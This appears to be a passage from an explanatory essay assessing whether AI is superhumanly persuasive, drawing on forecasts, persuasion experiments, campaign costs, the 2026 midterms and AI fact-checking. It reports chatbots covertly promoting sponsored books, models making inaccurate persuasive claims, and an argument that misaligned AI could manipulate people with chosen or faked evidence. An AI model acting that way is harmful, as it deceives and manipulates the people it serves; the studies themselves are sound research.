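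Barnes also described two milder possibilities. One was a companion that, after some months, affects a person's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The other was an assistant that people consider more reliable than their friends and allow to filter their news. She estimated a 15% chance of highly competent persuasion and a 30% chance of each milder kind. Each figure was the chance that the technology would be possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She called the numbers "very made-up".

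One of her reasons for taking the possibility seriously was that practice is cheap. If a developer pays people $20 an hour to have ten-minute chats with an AI and then report their opinions,

Conversations = ($100 million ÷ $20) × 6 = 30 million.

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he didn't specify which humans AI would surpass. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that events in 2025 proved him right, and warns that selling "understanding" as a product is dangerous. The article is weak support for the forecast, because a chatbot can win somebody's affection without being better than people at changing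 minds.

Kokotajlo returned to the subject in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and his co-authors describe as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the scenario, American defence officials worry in August 2027 that AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can. By December 2027, in the ending where the AI companies keep racing, one AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Those tasks would include persuasion, so the AI would be superhuman at it in the expert sense, by a wide margin.

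Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much less. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their essay as viewing AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction also uses the expert sense of superhuman persuasion, but for a harder task, because people give up nothing when they agree with a stranger about a policy.

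| Forecast | Sense of "superhuman" | Tested by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | None of the three | Hard to test, because it concerns the balance between persuasion and defences |
| Barnes, 2021 | Close to the strong sense, plus two milder cases | Not directly |
| Altman, 2023 | Not specified | In text conversation, for the lay and expert senses |
| *AI 2027* | Expert, by a wide margin | Not due until late 2027 |
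| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Expert, and against the listener's interest | Only indirectly |

### Contests with ordinary people

Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which AI was on average no more persuasive than people. By 2025, AI was more persuasive than lay people in some experiments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would agree more with the other side after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage could have been due to chance.

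In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than they were, whether it argued for correct answers or wrong ones.

The quiz is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because everyone who accepted a wrong answer lost money. But the human persuaders had no training, and the people who lost money didn't realise they were giving anything up, so the task was different from persuading someone to do something they know will hurt them.

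### Contests with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of superhuman persuasion in the expert sense, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants in the UK discussed one of ten policies by text with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human or AI.

The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. For the first, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. The second group was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The third was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

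The experts had a financial incentive to try. Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with their persuasive effect relative to the AI's. The canvassers earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
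| 132 random lay people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with the coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its advantage was larger among people who disagreed strongly at the start and among those who knew less about the issue.

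The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved someone. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. Both figures compare the debaters only with the AI from the same experiment. The 4.6 in the table is not a fair baseline because it uses an average over three experiments.

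No individual human clearly beat the AI either. The highest of the researchers' 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. Each person held too few conversations for a precise estimate, so the researchers pulled extreme results towards the group average. Without this adjustment, three estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin at the usual threshold, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

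From these results, Hackenburg and colleagues calculate a chance below 0.1% that another person from any of the groups would beat the AI. The calculation assumes that human talent follows a bell curve. This is reasonable for predicting how the next debater would do, but it is a poor basis for ruling out a rare talent such as Father Coughlin, the 1930s radio priest. They also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

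### Writing more in less time

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each. The AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI persuaders write messages of about 55 words and wait around 92 seconds before sending them.

The slowed-down AI did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI is therefore a real example of a persuader that wins only by writing more and faster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results "definitive" and describes the limits on length and speed as artificial. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 performed best, but he is right that a chatbot faces no such limits in ordinary use. The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

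Longer messages leave room for more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Restricting the AI also took about 12 points off participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, but only about half as much off their ratings of its empathy and of how enjoyable it was.

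Claim density can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Each of the debaters' claims was evidently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or listened better. When the AI could write freely, its advantage in number of claims was large enough to make up for this difference.

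Techdirt's report, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who sees these results as good news for human reasonableness. He argues that if AI persuades by supplying facts, reality limits what it can persuade people of. This argument is less convincing because people had trouble telling which claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

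Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. The limit Stafford hopes for therefore depends mostly on the companies that train the models and the people who instruct them.

### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment involved money, because participants can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each person chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

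Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7-pence gap between them and Claude is much too large to be due to chance. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

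This is good evidence that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act, at least when the action is small. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. The experimenters supplied the pound, and many people are glad to give to a children's charity, so donating it hardly goes against their interests. Persuading someone to give away a month's wages would be a much closer test.

The setting may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage. Fundraisers often rely on their voice and presence, but here they had to type. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or start writing before the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, who might put more trust in a message from a friend or a doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, which suggests that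 showing their faces might not have helped the experts much. But those studies didn't involve conversations with AI, and no one has yet run the contest in person.

### After ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on policy returned, typically ten months after their conversations.

| | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up |
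|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size. The remaining effect is still remarkable for a single conversation of about 14 minutes, and makes it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect, and the AI's lead over them had fallen to 1.5 points.

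Claude was very good at raising money on the day of the donation experiment, but it doesn't seem to have turned people into regular donors. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another pound, and neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser donated detectably more than the control group.

The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, and people who come back for another survey may differ from those who don't, although the AI's lead in attitudes held up in several checks for this. The evidence has a bigger gap, because the follow-up measured only the effect of isolated conversations. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might hear the same argument again before the first effect wears off. The effects might then add up, or the person might tire of the argument and stop listening.

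### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

AI is superhumanly persuasive in the lay sense and, in text conversation, in the expert sense too. Nothing in these experiments comes close to the strong sense. More than half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to an AI, even though the debaters had picked issues they expected to argue persuasively. People still disagree about whether better AI could be superhumanly persuasive in the strong sense.

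Evolution gives one reason to doubt superhuman persuasion. Barnes points out that our ancestors would have benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left for controlling people. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans have evolved "open vigilance", which means they compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning. If anyone could talk people into anything, listening would have done them more harm than good, and they would have stopped listening.

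Persuasion also differs from chess and mathematics, where AI has done extremely well. Humans did not evolve to prove theorems, so they may have left a lot of room for improvement in those fields. They may have left less in persuasion, which they have practised for as long as they have had language.

However, natural selection doesn't guarantee that humans are close to the limit of persuasive ability. It shaped birds for flight over more than a hundred million years, and aeroplanes still fly faster. Human vigilance also evolved against other humans, who get tired, know only a few subjects well and can hold only one serious conversation at a time. People may take a quick, detailed answer as a sign of competence, because it usually was one when all speakers were human. A chatbot can produce such an answer on any subject, even when the answer is false.

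A second reason for doubt is that nobody in history has had unlimited persuasive power. Demagogues persuaded many people, but they needed the right circumstances and failed to persuade large parts of the population. The CIA's MKUltra programme had little success in finding methods of mind control, although Barnes suspects that it was badly run. Political campaigns would pay a fortune for a message that reliably converted opponents, but the field experiments show that they haven't found one.

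The absence of such a human is decent evidence about what a speech or a short conversation can do, but weaker evidence about abilities that no human has had. For example, elite debaters did only 3.6 points better than random lay people in a short text conversation, and the AI beat the debaters by more than that. Before 2026, someone could easily have concluded from the debaters' small lead that they were near the limit for such conversations.

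Adding more claims probably won't make AI much more persuasive in a conversation of the same length. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one and was 4.2 points more persuasive. In the researchers' data, the effect rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so another threefold increase, to more than 110 claims, might add another 4 points or so. At the same density, the AI would have to write nearly 6,000 words. Reading them would take about 25 minutes at 240 words a minute, and the typical conversation lasted 14. This is a rough calculation from two kinds of AI, but it suggests that people would run out of reading time long before AI became superhuman at persuasion in the strong sense. A future model might avoid this limit by finding the few claims that matter most to each person.

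The better argument that AI persuasion could become very powerful relies on time and trust. Barnes thinks a friend or partner probably changes people's views far more than any advertisement, and that this kind of influence is scarce because human time is limited. An AI companion could give each user hours a day. If people trusted it more than their other sources and came back before the effect faded, it wouldn't need to change their minds permanently in one sitting. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 is therefore less reassuring, because the people in whom it was measured had no reason to talk to the same persuader again.

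An AI could also be more persuasive than a human debater without being able to control minds. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a long-time adviser after seeing evidence of betrayal. According to the paper, AI is unlikely to convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to. This seems the most plausible of the extreme views, because the victim could be reasoning normally from evidence that the AI had chosen or faked, and vigilance helps less against a false story that could easily have been true.

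Stafford replies that people can refuse to listen. They can close the chat, and many wouldn't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger unless they were paid. Refusing works well against an unwanted canvasser, but it would work less well against an assistant that someone already uses for their email and medical questions, because they would also have to give up its help.

To test this properly, researchers would give some people an assistant that favours one side of an issue, give others a neutral one, and follow both groups for months. They could do this with a harmless question, such as which of two good charities to support. But trying to talk volunteers into something ruinous would be unethical, so any direct evidence about the strong sense will probably come from what happens to people outside experiments.

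## Why greater persuasive skill may not bring greater influence

Most people in the experiments on AI persuasion talked to a chatbot because a researcher paid them to. A political campaign has to attract its own audience, and most people are busy with other things. A new model could therefore be much more persuasive than the old one in an experiment but change few additional minds across a country.

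A rough formula separates skill from influence:

Influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

To produce a number of people, the effect must be the share who change sides, not the average movement on a 100-point scale. Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat with its AI. 2% accept, the conversation wins over 5% of those, and 40% of that effect is left on election day:

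1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 400 voters

By the next election a new model has doubled the effect to 10%, but voters are tired of political chatbots and only 0.5% accept:

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 200 voters

The better persuader wins half as many people.

Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that real campaigns resemble this example. Some online content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The 2025 study of 19 models fits his argument, since its most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion only 1.7 times as far as the average one.

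### Attention and fixed views

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence, both good and bad, for the foreseeable future. For example, a chatbot that is excellent at helping people quit smoking can only help the smokers who talk to it.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of how firmly people hold their views, because few opinions are more settled than a choice between presidential candidates. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) describes the American experiment, in which 2,306 people rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Each then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one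 of the two. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate being promoted and had a larger effect on those who opposed that candidate.

The chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to an AFP report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles switched when asked how they would vote that day. He said a third of the American effect remained after a month.

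Fixed views seem to reduce AI's persuasive effect without eliminating it. Simon's argument would predict the smaller American effect, since voters had known Trump as a politician for nine years, but the countries differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the reason. The experiment doesn't address the problem of attention, because its participants came from online work platforms and knew beforehand that an AI would try to persuade them.

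### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for the cost of getting people's attention. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher had similar effects. They then paid for real conversations and divided the cost of each by the 5-point lasting effect.

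| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that a YouTube advertisement costs $0.05 per viewer and persuades 0.05% of viewers in the long run, which comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

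In their cost comparison, Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The low figure is still reasonable, given how little campaign contact achieves in field experiments, but chatbots would presumably lose some of their effect outside a survey too. If they lost half, they would cost $96 to $148 per persuaded voter. Whether AI is cheaper therefore depends on how much of the survey effect remains in the real world, which nobody has measured. Also, a "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about college tuition, and they may vote exactly as before.

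The experiment is more useful for what it reveals about engagement. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or about 0.9%. If half of American adults saw it and responded in the same way, the formula would give

130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000 people.

That is 0.04% of those who saw the invitation, about the same as YouTube's 0.05%. The chatbot affects each listener far more, but it has so few listeners that the advantage disappears. Chen and colleagues think even 57,000 may be too high, because people respond better to a university's advertisements than to most others.

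### When people start the conversation

The best reply to Simon is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots without anyone paying for their attention. When someone asks an assistant about a candidate, no one else has to reach them or get them to engage.

So far, not many people use chatbots for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also reports an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, who found that 5 to 18% of queries in his collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of these were factual questions, such as when the election was, and far fewer were requests for judgements, such as whom to vote for.

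A survey by a foundation of American political consultants suggests wider use. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. These figures don't contradict Pew's, because some voters may not follow through on their plans and some who read a search summary may not have wanted one. But they suggest that counting only people who deliberately use chatbots understates AI's reach.

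Factual questions leave some room for influence, since anyone who summarises a candidate's record has to choose what to include. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform called CampSight that tracks how models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite, and its director told *The Atlantic* that "we're campaigning for the AI vote now". The people who sell or promote such services have an incentive to believe they work. Showing that the services win votes would require comparing candidates who used them with similar candidates who didn't.

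### Repeated contact and falling costs

Another reply is that influence builds up over many exposures. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one advertisement is a tiny part of a person's lifetime exposure to political communication. Each exposure could have a very small effect even if exposure as a whole largely determined what people believe.

Effects can build up only if some of the last one is left when the next arrives. If every conversation adds the same amount and the same share always survives until the next, then

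Total effect = effect per conversation ÷ (1 − share left at the next conversation).

If each monthly conversation has a 5-point effect and 30% of it survives until the next, the total effect levels off at about 7 points. If the conversations are frequent enough for 80% to survive, it levels off at 25 points. The second figure probably overstates AI's influence, because people may have heard most of the facts already. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers generally accept that the effects of partisan media fade quickly and accumulate over many exposures, but it treats accumulation as an assumption that needs testing.

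Cheaper AI helps a campaign very little if it has to buy people's attention. In Chen and colleagues' first Meta campaign, each conversation cost $3.68, of which $0.05 went to running the model and the rest to advertising. A free model would have saved just over 1%. Lower AI costs matter a great deal more to a company that already has users, because it doesn't have to advertise to reach them.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

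Persuasion can also fail after someone engages, because a changed opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) measured both opinions and actions. In experiments in September 2025 and March 2026, chatbots tried to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The experiments produced 17,950 responses, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes.

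In the first experiment, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign an online petition than a control group, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely. In the first, they also gave the organisation behind the petition an extra 4.9% of their bonus. These are large effects, though signing takes only a minute.

The chatbots that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With only eight strategies, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected.

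The results for the fact-based prompt are harder to explain away. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but won no more signatures than they did. In the second, it increased signatures by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and where they would act increased them by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the strategies increased them by 23.7.

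Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. Conversations with AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support a petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. A campaign might therefore get more from AI by using it to talk to lukewarm supporters than to argue with opponents.

This complicates the premise that AI becomes more persuasive with each generation, because nearly all the comparisons between generations measured opinions. If newer models are more persuasive because they supply more facts, they may be no better at getting people to act. The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't show whether they are, since the researchers also changed the prompts and some of the petitions. They found broadly similar results across models and concluded that the main limit on this kind of persuasion may be getting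 people to engage at all.

### Choosing a book

That limit doesn't apply to shopping, because customers come to the chatbot with a question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue. They secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five AI models.

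| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

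The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each person named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias were scored as zero. The score was low even with labels, and the labels didn't significantly reduce persuasion.

The chatbots had a much larger effect on book choices than in politics, probably because few people feel strongly about which unfamiliar book to read. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of their book, only 30 to 39% kept the book. Persuasion changed which book people chose without detectably changing how many valued it above a dollar. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, so the chatbots had not simply pushed them into choices they regretted.

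### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns used AI heavily in November 2026, mostly to make videos. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, Mike Rogers's advertisement showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse, but El-Sayed won the election.

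The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle, whom KPBS quotes, suggested that the advertisements may have failed partly because they were often absurd. He may be right, but we can't tell from the election result. Democrats won widely, as many polls had predicted, and an advertisement could have gained a losing Republican half a point without anyone noticing. The videos are also weak evidence about conversational AI, because viewers couldn't argue with them. AI made them quicker and perhaps cheaper to produce, but viewers could still ignore them. One voter remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall what any of the videos had shown.

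Foreign operations had trouble finding an audience. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Alethea, another such company, reported that a Russian operation called Doppelgänger targeted the United States, Israel and France with more than 150,000 posts and over 1,000 bots. AI makes it easy to produce that many posts, but bots don't reach more voters by sharing one another's posts.

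An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The outlets already had readers, so this was a better way to reach people than trying to attract an audience. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran, not the midterms, and nobody has shown how many readers they persuaded.

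All three accounts come from companies with an interest in the subject. Graphika and Alethea sell this kind of analysis, and OpenAI's report on the Iranian operation described its own success in stopping misuse of its product. The companies can also report only the operations they detected. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some interference may have gone unnoticed. The midterms are therefore evidence that easily produced content doesn't always find an audience, but they don't show that AI had no influence.

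### When both sides have the same AI

Rival campaigns can buy the same models, and chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments persuaded people in both directions. If two campaigns are equally persuasive and reach the same number of each other's supporters, their effects on the result should roughly cancel. A new generation of models would then make both campaigns more persuasive without changing the margin.

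Two campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots can still differ in influence if one holds more conversations. Suppose each wins over 5 people per 100 conversations. If both hold 100,000 conversations, each gains 5,000 people and neither has an advantage. If one gets its chatbot into a popular messaging app and holds 400,000, it gains 20,000 people. Its rival, still holding 100,000, would gain only 10,000 even if it doubled its effect per conversation.

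Even when opposing campaigns' effects on votes cancel out, their other effects may not. Two campaigns that mobilise their supporters equally well will still produce more petitions and perhaps higher turnout. False claims from one side also don't correct false claims from the other. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had instructed them to rely on facts.

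An AI model may have no rival within a single conversation. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models in how well they promoted sponsored books, so the important factor was who wrote the instructions. A developer that favoured one party could repeatedly make that party's case to every user who asked about politics, without paying for advertising. The other party might have an equally good model but no users.

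Users who notice the bias may resist it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. But in the bookshop experiment, only 14.6% of people who talked to the covert chatbot reported any bias. The covert chatbot sold a third fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them freely, but a large developer could accept a weaker effect. If a gentle bias changed one mind in a thousand among 100 million users, it would change 100,000 minds.

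## AI that gets better at finding and explaining the truth

A chatbot that can argue for a candidate can also explain a court ruling or correct a rumour. If new models also get better at explaining and correcting, people will have better tools for resisting persuasion as AI becomes more persuasive. People who argue that AI is a moving target usually leave this out.

### Accuracy, learning and detection

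Epistemic capability consists of being accurate, helping a person become accurate, and helping a person detect a false argument. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model might correctly forecast a 70% chance that a river will flood a street, but word the warning in a way that only hydrologists understand, so the residents learn nothing from it.

A chatbot can also make someone more accurate without making them harder to fool. A pupil who copies correct answers from it has more true beliefs than before, but a confident liar could still mislead him just as easily. And a chatbot can help people spot a flawed argument even when it lacks the facts to settle the question. If a mayor claims credit because crime fell after he took office, a chatbot with no crime figures can still point out that crime may have been falling already.

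People may not notice whether AI is helping them find the truth. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, people who looked for news with GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate information.

### Forecasting against skilled humans

Forecasting is a good test of accuracy because nobody knows the answers yet, so a model can't have memorised them. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, where lower is better:

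Brier score = (probability given − outcome)², with the outcome 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who gave the winner of an election an 80% chance scores 0.04, and one who gave the loser an 80% chance scores 0.64. Forecasting contests use many questions because unlikely things happen, so a single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. People took the top two places in the platform's spring tournament, the Metaculus Cup, and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the summer Metaculus Cup, and other AIs came second and fifth,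 according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. During the tournament, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI winning at 15%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a rough idea of the pace. It estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale in July, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate

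Months until level = (36 − 31) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 5.6.

The September win came sooner than that, but the tournament has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. The warning is fair, and it comes from a forecaster who works with Preseen and would gain from exaggerating the results.

Narayanan and Kapoor are as sceptical about AI forecasting as about AI persuasion. They predicted that AI wouldn't forecast geopolitical events much better than trained humans, because these events depend partly on chance and skilled people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. A tie between AI and trained humans fits their view as well as it fits the view that AI will go on to surpass us. If AI keeps pulling ahead over the next year or two, their prediction will have failed.

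The contests also leave out the questions that would help voters most. A voter wants to know what would happen to crime if the city hired more police, not just whether crime will rise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like this about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions.

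### Fact-checking on X

On X, users can tag Grok under any post to ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

The quality of the answers is hard to establish. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok may be nearly as reliable as a professional, or the posts may have been so hard to rate that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test of whether 15 models could match the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly on their own and better when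 the researchers gave them relevant evidence. Progress in AI fact-checking may therefore depend as much on what a model can look up as on the model itself.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined the posts people asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. If Grok was right, people who doubted a post were about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. As a check, Wack and Warren ran a sample of the posts through Perplexity's model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't resolve.

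Older systems mostly ignore this kind of mistake. X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them, but X never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. Only 3.3% of the posts people had asked Grok about displayed a note of any kind. A chatbot can correct a false belief or keep someone from abandoning a true one by confirming it, and it answers within seconds.

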